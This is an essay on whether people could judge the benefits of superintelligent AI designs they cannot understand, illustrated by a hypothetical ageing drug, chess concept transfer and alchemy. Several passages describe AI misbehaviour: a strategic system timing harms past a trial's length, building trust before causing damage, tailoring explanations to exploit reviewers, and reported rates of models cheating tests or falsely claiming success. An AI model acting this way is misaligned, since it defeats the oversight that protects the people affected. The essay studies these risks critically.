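# Judging the benefits of superintelligent AI designs that no human can understand

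## The problem and the argument in outline

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems already propose drugs, proofs and computer programs, and people decide whether to use them. Usually some specialist can work out why a proposal should work. A system far more capable than any person might make proposals that no specialist could understand. People would need other grounds for accepting or rejecting them, and writers disagree about whether good enough grounds exist.

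Suppose an AI system proposes a compound and predicts that it will halt ageing in adults. Chemists can make the compound from the system's instructions, but no chemist or doctor can work out how it acts in the body, even with the system's explanation. A health ministry has to decide whether to license the compound.

Heidari and Mohseni (2026), in *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It*, imagine a similar case in which an oracle answers every question correctly, including a request for a vaccine against a new virus, but never explains why its answers are correct. They think most people would use the answers, and should. But they stipulate that the oracle is correct, whereas the ministry has no such assurance about the ageing compound, and the difficulty is how it could get one.

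Milder forms of the problem can arise with less powerful systems. *Automation Without Understanding* (2026) argues that institutions are beginning to delegate judgement to systems whose reasoning they cannot fully examine, and that such a system may still be right often enough to become indispensable. The essay says somebody must be able to ask what the system optimised, what evidence it left out, how its recommendation could fail and whether it answered the question it was asked. The ministry would want to ask the same questions about the compound.

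### Terms

The usual definition of a superintelligence, from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, is an intellect much more capable than the best humans in practically every field, including scientific creativity, general wisdom and social skills. The definition does not specify how anyone might build one.

A design is any technical proposal that people could carry out, such as a drug, a machine, a program or a plan. In the example, the design is the compound and the instructions for making and dosing it. It does not include the AI system that produced it, and people might understand either one without understanding the other. Chemists, for example, might understand the compound completely and still have no idea how the system found it.

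Human oversight means people judging what an AI system produces or does, with the power to reject, correct or stop it. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, define it as a deliberate activity in which people monitor a system and intervene to reduce its risks. They add that intervening takes two things: enough understanding to recognise when action is needed, and enough control to carry the action out. A ministry that may ban the compound but cannot tell whether it should has the control without the understanding. (Gaube and colleagues also warn of an illusion of control, which arises when an organisation gives people the responsibility for preventing harm but not the means.)

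Verification means establishing that a design has a stated property, by inspection, proof or testing. Inspection means studying the design and reasoning out what it will do, proof means deriving the property from explicit assumptions, and testing means using the design and recording what happens. All three methods need a specification, which is an exact statement of the property the design must have. "Halts ageing" is too vague to be a specification. "Over twenty years, the death rate of treated adults does not rise as they get older" comes closer, but it leaves out much that patients care about, such as whether they stay healthy.

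A design is beneficial if using it leaves the people it affects better off than they would have been without it, counting all of its effects. A design can meet its specification without being beneficial, because the specification may omit something that matters.

### Three questions about a design

To judge whether the compound is beneficial, we have to ask whether it does what the system predicts, whether it also does harm, and whether the result is good for people.

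Researchers know roughly how to test the predicted effect. They would settle on a measure of ageing, give the compound to some people and not to others, and compare the two groups, though this might take decades.

Harm is more open-ended, because nobody can list in advance everything an unfamiliar substance might do. The compound might cause tumours after thirty years, or damage that appears only in the children of people who took it. A hidden harm is a bad effect like these that the available checks do not reveal before the design is in wide use. To rule out hidden harms, researchers would have to show that there are none in any of the organs, people or years they have not examined.

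Even a complete medical record would not settle whether the result is good. A society whose members did not age would face new decisions about births, careers, inheritance and political office, and people who agreed on every medical fact could still disagree about whether they wanted to live in it. Better prediction would not obviously resolve that disagreement. Heidari and Mohseni argue that even an AI that perfectly predicted what people value would not settle what they should pursue, because people form their goals, and make them legitimate, by deliberating about them.

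Any combination of answers is possible. The compound might halt ageing but cause cancer, or it might be harmless but do nothing. It might also work as predicted and injure nobody, but lead to a way of life that most people would have refused had they foreseen it.

### Three grades of not understanding

"No human understands it" can describe three quite different situations.

In the mildest case, no single person understands the design but a group does. A biochemist might know how the compound binds to its targets, a cell biologist what the cell does next, and a physician how the change shows up in a patient. Heidari and Mohseni accept that a group can understand what no member fully grasps, because its members hold different parts and depend on one another. But they require that human members actually hold the parts between them and that the community as a whole be able to check and contest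 the result, since otherwise saying that the group understands would mean nothing.

There are also designs that nobody understands yet. Heidari and Mohseni point out that doctors used general anaesthesia for more than a century without a complete account of its mechanism, and that they still use lithium that way. The philosopher Paul Humphreys has a definition that fits such cases, which San Pedro quotes and analyses in *Degrees of Epistemic Opacity*. A process is epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if that person does not then know all of its epistemically relevant elements, the ones that bear on what we can know about it. Because the definition refers to a given time, a process that is opaque this year may be clear in ten years.

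The most severe case is a design that nobody could understand, even with help. Humphreys calls a process essentially epistemically opaque to someone when their nature makes it impossible for them to know all of its relevant elements. This definition does not depend on time, so waiting does not help. San Pedro argues that opacity comes in degrees and that practice may reduce it, but that a person's cognitive limits can restrict how far it falls.

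Humphreys' standard is so strict that he counts computer simulations as essentially opaque, because they run through too many steps, too quickly, for any person or group to reproduce. Yet a physicist who could never follow each step may know the equations well and see why the simulation came out as it did. A design is beyond human understanding, in the sense that causes trouble for the ministry, if people could not grasp the main reasons it works, however patiently someone taught them.

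*Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) argues that we should expect such designs. Following an explanation takes a certain level of cognitive ability, and for some ideas that level may be above the smartest human's. The paper gives the example of a small child who asks where babies come from. Adults can tell the simple but false story of the stork, or give a true technical account that the child can't understand. People who asked a superintelligence to explain the compound might face the same choice of answers. Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment, describes a related idea, strong cognitive uncontainability, in its entry *Cognitive uncontainability*. It applies when an agent uses facts we don't know, so that we couldn't recognise that its solution works even if we saw it.

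When the compound arrives, nobody can tell whether people just don't understand it yet or never can. Even ten years of failed attempts to explain it wouldn't settle the question. The difference matters a good deal to the ministry, because delay would lead to understanding in the first case but only to more deaths in the second.

### The argument

The pessimistic position can be set out as five premises and a conclusion.

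1. A superintelligence will produce designs that no human can understand.
2. People who do not understand a design cannot verify its benefits by inspection.
3. Tests and proofs leave important harms unchecked.
4. Laypeople therefore rely on experts, and here the experts cannot check either.
5. Relying on AI systems to do the checking presupposes the trust in question.

Conclusion: people could not know such a design to be beneficial.

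This argument is a reconstruction that combines claims from several authors. None of them gives it in exactly this form, and some would reject its conclusion.

The closest published source for the claims about understanding and inspection is *AGI Ruin*, a 2022 list of dangers from artificial general intelligence (AGI) by Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Yudkowsky reasons that a system more capable than its overseers will consider options they do not, and that the consequences of its outputs will depend on a world they only partly know. A plan that people could not have made themselves must also draw on something they did not know, even if only that these steps lead to that result, so their own knowledge will not tell them everything the plan will do. Yudkowsky's strongest statement on checking is that no "pivotal" output, meaning one powerful enough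 to save the world, is safe to use merely because humans checked it. The reconstruction goes beyond *AGI Ruin* by applying the same reasoning to a single drug.

This report draws on Heidari and Mohseni for the limits of tests and proofs. Repeating a study shows that its result is robust. A formal proof, written so that a computer can check every step, shows that a formal statement follows, provided that the statement captures what people meant and the checking program is sound. Neither method covers an effect that nobody thought to include. A five-year trial of the ageing compound in adults would not show what happens in year thirty, and a proof about how the molecule binds to one protein would not cover the body's other proteins.

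The premise about experts starts from the fact that most people take medicines in a state of epistemic dependence, which means they believe the medicine works on the word of others whose reasons they cannot assess. They rely on an expert community, a group of specialists who check one another's work. Heidari and Mohseni find this acceptable among humans because some member of the community does understand, and others can question that person and hold them to account. If no human understands the compound, the patient relies on the doctor, the doctor on the regulator and the regulator on the pharmacologists, who have nobody to ask. The conclusion Heidari and Mohseni draw from this is more limited than the argument's. They would allow doctors to use a treatment that had passed clinical trials, so long as the scientific record marked it as verified but not yet understood.

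One reply is that other AI systems could examine the compound. Researchers who work on scalable oversight, or methods for letting weaker judges supervise more capable systems, hope to make something like this work. The worry, stated in the last premise, is that if the ministry cannot tell whether to trust the system that proposed the compound, it needs some reason to trust the system that reviews it, and a third system would raise the same question. According to Heidari and Mohseni, confirming that an AI is accurate and pursues human ends requires a check that does not rest wholly on the systems being examined.

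The argument proceeds by elimination, so it succeeds only if every route fails. One route that worked well enough would block the conclusion, and several weak ones combined might too. The conclusion is about knowledge, so it allows that the compound might in fact be very beneficial and that a patient with a year to live might sensibly take it without knowing. Whether the conclusion is significant depends on what "know" means. If knowing requires certainty, the conclusion is trivial, because people do not know in that sense that any medicine is beneficial. The claim is serious only if it means that people could not have even the kind of evidence on which they reasonably accept ordinary drugs.

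### Honest error and deception

The five premises do not require the AI system to have a harmful aim. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) considers a plan to have AI agents carry out alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems act as people intend. The paper assumes that no agent is scheming, which it defines as covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective. It argues that the agents could still produce a convincing but disastrously mistaken case that the next system is safe.

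Much of this research consists of tasks that have no clear criteria for success and on which human judgement errs systematically. Training on human approval discourages only the mistakes that reviewers notice, so the remaining errors are concentrated where review is weakest. Some will be unlike human errors. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of an agent that gives a file a name that reveals to the model under test that it is being tested for scheming, a mistake a human researcher would be unlikely to make. Ten papers that each point towards safety also provide much weaker evidence than they seem to if they all share one mistaken assumption. Ten favourable studies of the ageing compound would have the same defect if they all relied on a blood marker that turned out not to track ageing.

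Errors are fairly common in the models of early 2026. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' figures for impossible coding tasks, on which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of samples. They add that many such errors are still fairly easy to catch, and that in most fields later work corrects earlier mistakes. They worry about alignment because there might be no chance to correct the first serious mistake. Drugs are normally safer in this respect, since regulators can withdraw them. The ageing compound would be less safe than most drugs if its harms took decades to appear and most adults had begun taking it by then.

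Possible deception makes every check harder to interpret. MIRI argues that a system aware of its strategic position can choose its visible behaviour to mislead the people watching it, including about how capable it is. A ten-year trial has some chance of catching an honest mistake in the compound, because the harm could appear at any time. But a system that aimed to cause harm and knew the length of the trial could design a compound whose damage began in year fifteen. Earlier successes would also reassure the ministry less, because such a system would have reason to supply good drugs until it had won enough trust. The system's explanations would need the same caution. *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence* notes that an AI could fit an explanation to a particular person's mental capacity and exploit that person's limitations.

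## Whether a design can be beyond all human understanding

The pessimistic argument starts from the premise that a superintelligence will produce designs no human can understand. The evidence for this premise comes from thought experiments about past technology, from mathematics and from chess, and most of it supports only a weaker claim.

### Unpredictable moves

Arbital explains one part of the problem, Vingean unpredictability, with the example of Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Anyone who could say in advance exactly where Deep Blue would move could play at least as well as Deep Blue, simply by making the predicted moves. A weaker player therefore cannot predict them all. The same reasoning covers any system that is better than people at reaching some goal. (The name comes from the novelist Vernor Vinge.)

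This shows little about understanding, though. A chess player can often see the point of a strong move once it is played, even if they would never have found it. Likewise, chemists who could not have guessed which compound the system would propose might understand it quite well once they saw it.

A system can also be unpredictable without being better than people. According to Arbital, this may happen when the system searches among options that people find hard to handle. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, expect AI systems to be superhuman at some tasks and worse than people at others, sometimes within a single field. If so, baffling designs may come from systems that are not superintelligent, and a design's strangeness is no evidence that it is good.

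Some domains are too small to contain a design that no human could understand. People can learn to play tic-tac-toe perfectly, for example, so even a superintelligence could not make a move beyond their understanding.

### A sketch of an air conditioner

Strong cognitive uncontainability, where an agent relies on facts we do not know, comes closer to the premise. Arbital's example is people in the 11th century who want to cool a house. They could understand a plan to run cold river water over nearby surfaces, but they would not recognise a sketch of an air conditioner as a way to cool anything. A longer entry, *Strong uncontainability*, lists some of the facts they would be missing, such as how pressure relates to temperature and how electricity can drive a compressor. Even someone who drew the exact blueprint by chance would not expect the machine to work.

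Arbital attaches two conditions to the example: nobody explains the machine, and nobody runs it.

A patient teacher could explain the air conditioner by demonstrating that air warms when squeezed and cools when it expands, then moving on to the compressor. Electricity would take longer to teach, but schoolchildren now learn the basics. The air conditioner is therefore a design that people did not yet understand but could be taught. The example doesn't show how well teaching works between very different minds, because everyone in it is human. *Strong uncontainability* leaves open whether a superintelligence might have abilities that nobody could explain to us even after we had seen them at work, just as nobody could explain an air conditioner to a chimpanzee.

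Now suppose that someone switches the machine on without any explanation of how it works. The room gets cooler, so the people in it learn that the machine works, but not why. They learn much less about its harms. Some refrigerants used in the 20th century damaged the ozone layer, and nobody could have discovered that from the drop in a room's temperature.

If both conditions are removed, little of the difficulty remains. The example is therefore better evidence for the second premise, that people cannot judge an unexplained design by inspecting it, than for the claim that there are some designs people can never understand.

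How often a superintelligence would use facts unknown to us depends on the field. *Strong uncontainability* points out that people in the 10th century lacked physical laws that were known by the 20th, and asks why ours should be the first generation to know them all. But chemists understand the rules of chemistry well enough to be confident that no agent, however clever, will turn lead into gold with ordinary reagents. The entry counts human psychology among the fields where surprises are likely, because it is complicated and has many unknown pathways. The biology of ageing looks more like psychology in this respect, even though its chemistry is familiar.

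### Deutsch's universal explainers

The physicist David Deutsch rejects the astrophysicist Martin Rees's suggestion that parts of reality may be beyond our brains, just as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee's. In a passage from *The Beginning of Infinity*, reproduced in *David Deutsch on universal explainers and AI*, Deutsch asks what the brain is supposed to lack. If it lacks speed or memory, computers can supply them, as pencil and paper have for centuries. If it lacks something else, which no machine could supply, then Rees is claiming that the world is not explicable. Deutsch thinks this claim amounts to an appeal to the supernatural, which could be used to defend any myth.

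The part about speed and memory rests on a result in the theory of computation. A universal computer can run any program that any other computer can run, given enough time and memory. In the interview *David Deutsch*, Deutsch told Dwarkesh Patel that the brain is a universal computer, so its hardware limits us only in speed and memory, and that people could extend both with whatever technology gave another mind its advantage. The same theory also limits AI. In *David Deutsch & Steven Pinker (First Ever Public Dialogue)*, a conversation published by Joseph Walker, Deutsch says that no AI can exceed the computational abilities of a universal Turing machine, the idealised general-purpose computer.

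A person can run a program without understanding it. One of the replies in *David Deutsch on universal explainers and AI* gives the example of a child in kindergarten who could learn to manipulate the symbols of Boolean logic and so, in principle, carry out any computation step by step. The child would have no idea what the steps were for. A pharmacologist who worked through the system's reasoning about the ageing compound one operation at a time might be in the same position.

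Another reply in that discussion is that brains are finite, and a limit on how much a mind can hold is in effect a limit on which theories it can entertain. Deutsch's defenders answer that people can create more memory whenever they need it. People can add storage, but notes help only if someone can take the important points back in and reason with them. Among the bottlenecks Chilson and Schwitzgebel list are that people have very little working memory, read slowly and soon forget what they have learned. Deutsch grants that these limits matter in practice, and mentions route-planning problems that would take us longer than the age of the universe to solve. Patel doubts that anyone could expand a brain's speed and memory as easily as Deutsch supposes.

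I do not think either side has settled whether a design can be beyond all human understanding in principle. Nobody can give an example of an idea that people are unable to think, but we would not expect to have one even if there were many. Deutsch's universality claim is about what people could understand with unlimited time and additions to their brains, so even if it is true, the ministry still has to decide with the pharmacologists it has.

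### A proof too long to read

At least one mathematical proof is impossible for a person to follow solely because of its length. It concerns the Boolean Pythagorean triples problem, which asks whether the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on can be divided into two groups so that neither contains a triple with *a*² + *b*² = *c*², such as 3, 4 and 5. *Solving and Verifying the boolean Pythagorean Triples problem via Cube-and-Conquer* (Heule, Kullmann and Marek, 2016) proved that they cannot.

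As *Artificial intelligence and inherent mathematical difficulty* (2024) explains, the whole numbers from 1 to 7,824 can be divided into two groups so that neither group contains all three numbers of a Pythagorean triple (a² + b² = c²), but the numbers from 1 to 7,825 cannot. For any such limit, mathematicians can write a logical formula in which a true-or-false variable records the group of each number that occurs in a triple. The formula has a solution exactly when such a division exists. Heule and colleagues used a computer to show that the formula for 7,825 has none. The search took about two days on 800 processor cores, and the resulting proof fills almost 200 terabytes. Someone who read 25 characters a second without sleeping would need about 250,000 years to read it, and about 86 years to read even the compressed 68-gigabyte certificate.

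The result is not in much doubt. *Efficient Certified Resolution Proof Checking* (2016) describes how a formally verified program checked a reconstructed version of the proof, divided into a million cases. People also understand the question, its translation into a formula and the search method. But the only reason they can find in the proof for why no division works once the numbers reach 7,825 is that every case fails.

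*On the Dynamics of Observation and Semantics* (2026) treats understanding a move or a strategy as breaking it into a chain of steps, each simple enough for a human. If the strategy cannot be compressed, the paper argues, no such chain exists, although people can still check that the strategy succeeded. This account also needs a limit on the number of steps, because the triples proof breaks down into steps that a person could check, but there are far too many of them.

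If no shorter proof exists, a superintelligence would understand the triples no more deeply than we do, and would only work through the cases faster. Some designs might be like this. The ageing compound could work because thousands of small effects in the body happen to balance, with no main reason that anyone could state. No human would understand the compound, even though it would not depend on any superhuman idea.

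### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

*On the Dynamics of Observation and Semantics* takes its main example from the board game Go. In 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol, and experts at first dismissed its 37th move in the second game as a mistake. The paper presents the reason for the move as physically inaccessible to humans. But it also reports that people later saw the move as the turning point of the game, so they had evidently learned something about it.

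*Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) tested this kind of learning directly. AlphaZero is a DeepMind program that taught itself chess by playing against itself. An earlier study, *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, had found many human chess concepts in its neural network, even though the program had never seen a human game. Schut and colleagues looked for concepts that AlphaZero had but people lacked.

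They started from the lines of play that AlphaZero considers when it searches ahead. In each position they took the line it judged best and compared it with inferior ones. The network represents every board position as a long list of numbers, *z*. The researchers looked for another list, *v*, that would score the best line at least as high as an inferior one at every step *t*:

*v* · *z*ₜ(best) ≥ *v* · *z*ₜ(inferior)

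The dot means multiplying the matching entries and adding up the results. Many lists can meet this condition, so they chose the one whose entries had the smallest total size. This tends to leave most entries at zero and makes it likelier that the list captures a single idea. A list of this kind is what the study calls a concept. (For some concepts the inequality runs the other way, because the plan is to avoid something.)

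The researchers tested whether each candidate concept could be taught. They took an earlier version of AlphaZero that seldom found the right moves in positions illustrating the concept, trained it on some of those positions and tested it on others. This removed 97.6% of the candidates. They then dropped 27.1% of the remainder, keeping only concepts that the patterns in AlphaZero's games could reproduce better than the patterns in human games could.

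Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, each tried to solve a set of puzzles, studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's lines of play, and then tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. They got no verbal explanation and no labels showing which puzzles shared a concept. Together they solved 25% of the puzzles before studying AlphaZero's play and 47% after. One went from 0 out of 12 to 5 out of 12, another from 4 to 7, and another from 3 to 5. The fourth went from 6 out of 16 to 7 out of 15. Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two.

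In one puzzle, the grandmaster developed a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero used the bishop to provoke Black into moving a pawn, then retreated it to the same square, and later sacrificed its queen. The sacrifice works only because the pawn move weakened Black's king. A good club player could probably follow this once someone had pointed it out.

Schut and colleagues call the study a proof of concept, which seems right. There were only four players, and no untaught group for comparison. The lesson may also have prompted them to look for odd moves in general. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's, so a player could have picked up a pattern without being able to say why it worked, and the study did not measure whether anyone went on to win more games. Nor do the results tell us what share of AlphaZero's knowledge people could learn, since the researchers had already selected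 for teachable concepts. (The ones they discarded were not all too hard for people. Some were already familiar, or applied to a single position.)

Other evidence suggests that many of the ideas chess programs use are unfamiliar to us. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) examined a different network that plays at grandmaster level. Its early layers encoded human concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy, but its deeper layers did so with only 50–65%. People may still be able to learn unfamiliar ideas, as the grandmasters did.

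### From chess to medicine

Chess players know all the rules of the game. A grandmaster may overlook a consequence of those rules, but a program has no undiscovered rule to exploit, so the air conditioner problem cannot arise. The grandmasters were learning new ways to use facts they already had, but to understand the ageing compound, pharmacologists might first have to learn new facts about the body and confirm them by experiment.

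It is also easy to measure in chess whether teaching has worked. Schut and colleagues chose chess partly because a useful idea is easier to recognize there than at the frontiers of science or medicine. AlphaZero could supply many solved positions for each concept, and the players were among the best in the world at learning from examples. A ministry might have only one compound to learn from and no known answers to check its understanding against.

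*The Industrialization of Research* (2026) compares AI-made scientific theories to a chess engine's moves. People trust the moves because the engine wins, and they might come to trust the theories because their predictions came true, without anybody understanding them. The comparison works for theories that make many predictions that can be checked quickly. It works less well for a drug whose harms could take thirty years to appear, because the evidence of its safety would come too late to help decide whether to use it.

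Chess does show that people can learn some of what a superhuman system knows. It also suggests that teaching this knowledge takes deliberate work, since the researchers had to extract the concepts, filter them and find suitable examples. Allowing only familiar ideas would avoid that work, but *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) argues that an AI limited to recombining human concepts would also be limited in what it could discover. A ministry that accepted only designs built from known ideas might never be offered the compound.

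### Where intelligence runs out

Some problems may be too hard for any intelligence. Heninger and Johnson, in *Superintelligence is not omniscience*, argue this for chaotic systems, in which small errors grow exponentially. Weather forecasts, for instance, become useless after about ten days. If the error in a forecast doubled every day, measuring the atmosphere a thousand times more precisely would add only about ten days to the forecast, because ten doublings multiply an error by roughly a thousand. Perfect measurement seems physically impossible, so no amount of intelligence removes the limit. Heninger and Johnson think chaos in the brain probably makes some important aspects of human behaviour unpredictable too, though they say this is unsettled.

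Steven Pinker, the psychologist in Walker's dialogue, points to a different limit, and Deutsch agrees with him. Much knowledge has to come from experiments, and a clinical trial can't be rushed.

I see no reason why these limits should keep designs simple enough for us to follow. Readers of Heninger and Johnson's essay replied that a capable agent would choose plans that do not require predicting the unpredictable, much as a good pinball player keeps the ball away from the more chaotic parts of the table. Such a plan might be more reliable, but the reasons it worked could be just as hard to understand. An air conditioner works in weather that nobody can forecast, but that would not have helped anyone in the 11th century understand the sketch.

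The limits do help people judge some of what a system tells them. If it claimed it could forecast the weather on a given day next year, they could reject this without understanding its method. They would also have reason to doubt a confident prediction of how a society without ageing would develop over a century, even if the system was honest and understood the compound perfectly.

### Which grade is plausible

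A superintelligence would very likely produce designs that no single person understands but a group does, since people already make such designs. It would also quite likely produce designs that nobody understands yet. Many devices would have baffled people in earlier times, and AlphaZero learned chess concepts that were new to world champions.

The case for designs that nobody could ever understand is weaker. The best evidence is the triples proof, because the result may have no short explanation, and a design could be opaque in the same way. A superintelligence might also grasp a short, powerful idea that no human could learn, but the only support for this is the analogy with chimpanzees. Deutsch's argument gives some reason to distrust that analogy, though the possibility remains open.

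The ministry faces the same problem even if humans could eventually understand the compound. If pharmacologists would need fifty years of teaching to understand it, nobody will understand it when the ministry has to decide.

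## What the comparison with alchemy shows

Alchemists spent centuries trying to turn cheap metals into gold and to make elixirs that would prolong life. They had no chemical theory they could use to rule out hopeless recipes. Several arguments about AI draw on their example and reach different conclusions. The history of gold and elixirs is relevant to whether people can check a product they do not understand. Hubert Dreyfus, Ali Rahimi, and Eliezer Yudkowsky with Nate Soares have likened AI research itself to alchemy, though they meant different things by it. Scott Alexander wrote a story about an Alchemist whose art takes longer than a lifetime to learn.

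### Gold and elixirs

A 16th-century prince who employed an alchemist did not have to understand the recipe to judge the result. If the alchemist produced a lump of yellow metal, an assayer could find out whether it was gold without knowing where it had come from. The assayer could rub the metal on a touchstone, a dark, fine-grained stone, and compare the streak with streaks from alloys of known purity. Cupellation took longer but was more exact. The assayer melted a weighed sample with lead in a porous cup and let air flow over it. The lead and any base metals oxidized and soaked into the cup, leaving a bead of gold and silver. The assayer then dissolved the silver in nitric acid and weighed the gold that was left.

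Princes needed such tests. Rulers relied on alchemists to bolster their political fortunes, according to Chicago Reference's summary of Tara Nummedal's *Alchemy and Authority in the Holy Roman Empire*, a history of working alchemists that draws on contracts, criminal trials and laboratory inventories. But claiming to make precious metals was enough to make an alchemist suspect, as Nicholas Popper notes in a review with the same title. Philipp Sömmering and Anna Zieglerin, alchemists at the court of Duke Julius of Braunschweig-Wolfenbüttel, were executed in February 1575 for crimes that included deception.

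The best scientific opinion of the next century would not have protected a prince either. Robert Boyle, one of the founders of modern chemistry, left a recipe for gold among his papers. According to an article in Quartz, the philosopher John Locke found it after Boyle's death, wrote to Isaac Newton about it and began gathering the materials to try it. All three took gold-making seriously, and they were wrong about it. But if the recipe had yielded a yellow metal, an ordinary assayer could have told them whether it was gold.

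Assays have weaknesses. A touchstone tests only the surface, so a thick coating of gold can pass. Platinum is denser than gold and, like gold, survives cupellation, and in the 18th century Spanish officials feared that counterfeiters would mix the two. Assayers had developed their methods to detect the counterfeits they knew, so they had to develop new ones for platinum. A superintelligence that wanted people to accept a bad product could similarly look for one that passes the existing tests for a reason nobody has encountered before.

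An assay can detect fake gold, but it doesn't show that making real gold would do any good. England banned the "multiplication" of gold in 1404, and the Quartz article explains that many people thought success would upset the economic and social order. In 1440, Henry VI issued licences to regulate alchemy, which Lenn Goodman's *Alchemy, Mythology, and Artificial Intelligence* attributes to a wish to control inflation. Large amounts of real gold would have been a problem that no assayer could detect.

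Elixirs were much harder to check. The first recorded event that scholars confidently count as Chinese alchemy took place in 133 BC, when Li Shaojun gave Emperor Wu instructions for reaching immortality, according to the University of Oxford's *Chinese Alchemy*. Many elixirs contained mercury or arsenic. At least five emperors of the Tang dynasty (618–907) died from taking mercury elixirs, according to *Fluid Being*. Alchemists kept making such elixirs for about two thousand years, even though it was common knowledge that they could kill.

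Nobody can confirm that an elixir has made someone immortal. A man who takes one at 40 and feels well at 50 has learned almost nothing about whether he will live for ever, since most people who take no elixir also survive those ten years. Meanwhile, mercury from the elixir may be building up in his body without obvious symptoms.

Even when an elixir did fast and violent harm, people did not always count this against it. A Tang general named Li took pellets supplied by an adept named Sun. His abdomen soon hardened, he could not eat, and he lay unconscious for many days. He came round after a Daoist adept purged him, but Sun reproached him for giving up when he had almost transcended. Li took another three thousand pellets and died in 794. Sun had described the poisoning as progress, so Li took encouragement from symptoms that should have warned him.

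People can therefore check a product without a theory if they have a reliable test of the property they want, decide in advance what would count as failure, and can get the result before they have to commit themselves.

The ageing compound is partly like gold, because chemists can establish that a batch contains the right molecule, and how pure it is, without knowing what the molecule does. Doctors could also check a prediction by the system that the compound will lower the level of some protein in the blood within a month. But the ministry wants to know whether people who take the compound for decades will stay alive and well. On that question, the ministry's position is closer to that of the Tang emperors, although it can run trials and they could not.

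The ministry could at least avoid the general's mistake by deciding before any trial which results would make it reject the compound. If it did not, and volunteers began to have fevers, the AI system might explain them as a sign of tissue renewing itself. No pharmacologist could tell whether this was true, and the ministry would be under pressure to carry on.

For some designs, people would have something close to an assay. If the system proposed a battery, engineers could take a day to measure how much charge it held and a few months to measure how fast it wore out, even if they didn't understand its chemistry. They would know less about what happened to the batteries in landfill.

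### Fields without a theory

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus compared AI research to alchemy in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965). Alchemists had early success distilling quicksilver from what looked like dirt, and after several hundred years of failing to make gold, they still would not believe that chemical methods cannot turn one metal into another. Physicists later made gold from lead, but only by changing the nucleus of the atom. Dreyfus thought early successes had misled AI researchers in a similar way, because they took success at simple tasks as progress towards general intelligence.

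Chess was one of Dreyfus's examples. Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, predicted in 1957 that a computer would be world champion within ten years. In 1960 the program Simon wrote with Allen Newell and J. C. Shaw lost to a ten-year-old novice in 35 moves. Dreyfus concluded that digital computers would make little progress in chess and none in natural language.

This was a poor forecast, since digital computers now handle both very well. It also concerned a different problem from the ministry's, because anyone could see that Simon's program had lost and that Deep Blue had won in 1997. Dreyfus's taunt that the alchemists had not made a speck of gold also depends on people being able to recognise gold.

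Machine learning was doing well in 2017 when Rahimi, a researcher at Google, accepted an award at a conference in the field and told the audience that their work had become alchemy. Windows on Theory's *Looking for car keys under the streetlight* (2018) explains that this meant researchers increasingly used tricks that worked in practice but that they understood very poorly. Rahimi and Recht wrote in *An Addendum to Alchemy* (2017) that they had not intended an insult. By alchemy they meant a method that produces practical results. They wanted simple, controlled experiments to explain those results, and cared about this more than about mathematical theory.

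One of Rahimi and Recht's own examples shows how experts who lack an explanation can see a failure and still mistake what kind of failure it is. A colleague's network had stopped training properly after a small change in how the software rounded numbers, and their talk presented this as a sign that the training method was fragile. Another colleague then found that the new rounding had turned a setting of 0.999 into 1, which made the program divide by zero. Rahimi and Recht accepted that this was an ordinary software bug, but they stood by two other examples in which changing only the order of additions led to very different training results.

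In *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*, the AI researcher Yann LeCun called the comparison with alchemy insulting and wrong. He argued that working devices have almost always come before the theory that explains them, as the telescope came before optics and the steam engine before thermodynamics. Waiting for theory can also delay useful work. According to LeCun, researchers neglected neural networks for more than ten years because they could not prove that training would succeed, even though it often did.

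LeCun's examples are good evidence that people can make useful things before they understand them. But users of these inventions could quickly see whether they worked. When Galileo showed a telescope to the senators of Venice in 1609, they could spot ships far out at sea and then wait for the same ships to sail into harbour. Machine learning researchers can do a similar check by trying a trained network on examples it has not seen and counting the mistakes, which is why the field could advance so far on poorly understood tricks.

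Practice without theory has a more mixed record where the effects are slow. *From Alchemy to AIchemy* (Alán Aspuru-Guzik, 2026) describes how Mesoamerican cooks soaked and boiled maize with ash, which makes it more nutritious. Generations of people had tried out this custom, though they had no chemistry to explain why it worked. Farmers in Europe later adopted maize without the ash, and many of the poor who lived on it developed pellagra, a disease caused by a lack of the vitamin niacin, which the ash treatment makes available. Doctors argued about the cause until the 20th century.

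Yudkowsky and Soares of MIRI apply the comparison to AI alignment. Their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) has a chapter called *An Alchemy, Not a Science* on how AI companies are trying to align a superintelligence. In an online supplement, *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*, they object to the plan of having AI systems solve alignment, partly because people could not tell which of the proposed solutions were right.

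They reason that a real solution would require understanding far more about intelligence than anyone does now, since scientists have made little progress on this in 70 years. An AI able to supply that understanding would also be able to deceive. Researchers would then have to tell correct and honest proposals from mistaken or deceptive ones, in a subject they had not been able to work out themselves. Sending proposals back until nobody could find a flaw would not help much, because the system might make them more complicated until reviewers could no longer find the remaining flaws.

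Alignment researchers are in a worse position than the researchers Rahimi was addressing, because the property they want is so hard to test. They want to know how a superintelligence will behave once people can no longer correct it, but they can only observe weaker systems that people can still correct. A method that works on the weaker systems may not work on a superintelligence, and without a theory nobody can tell which differences between them matter.

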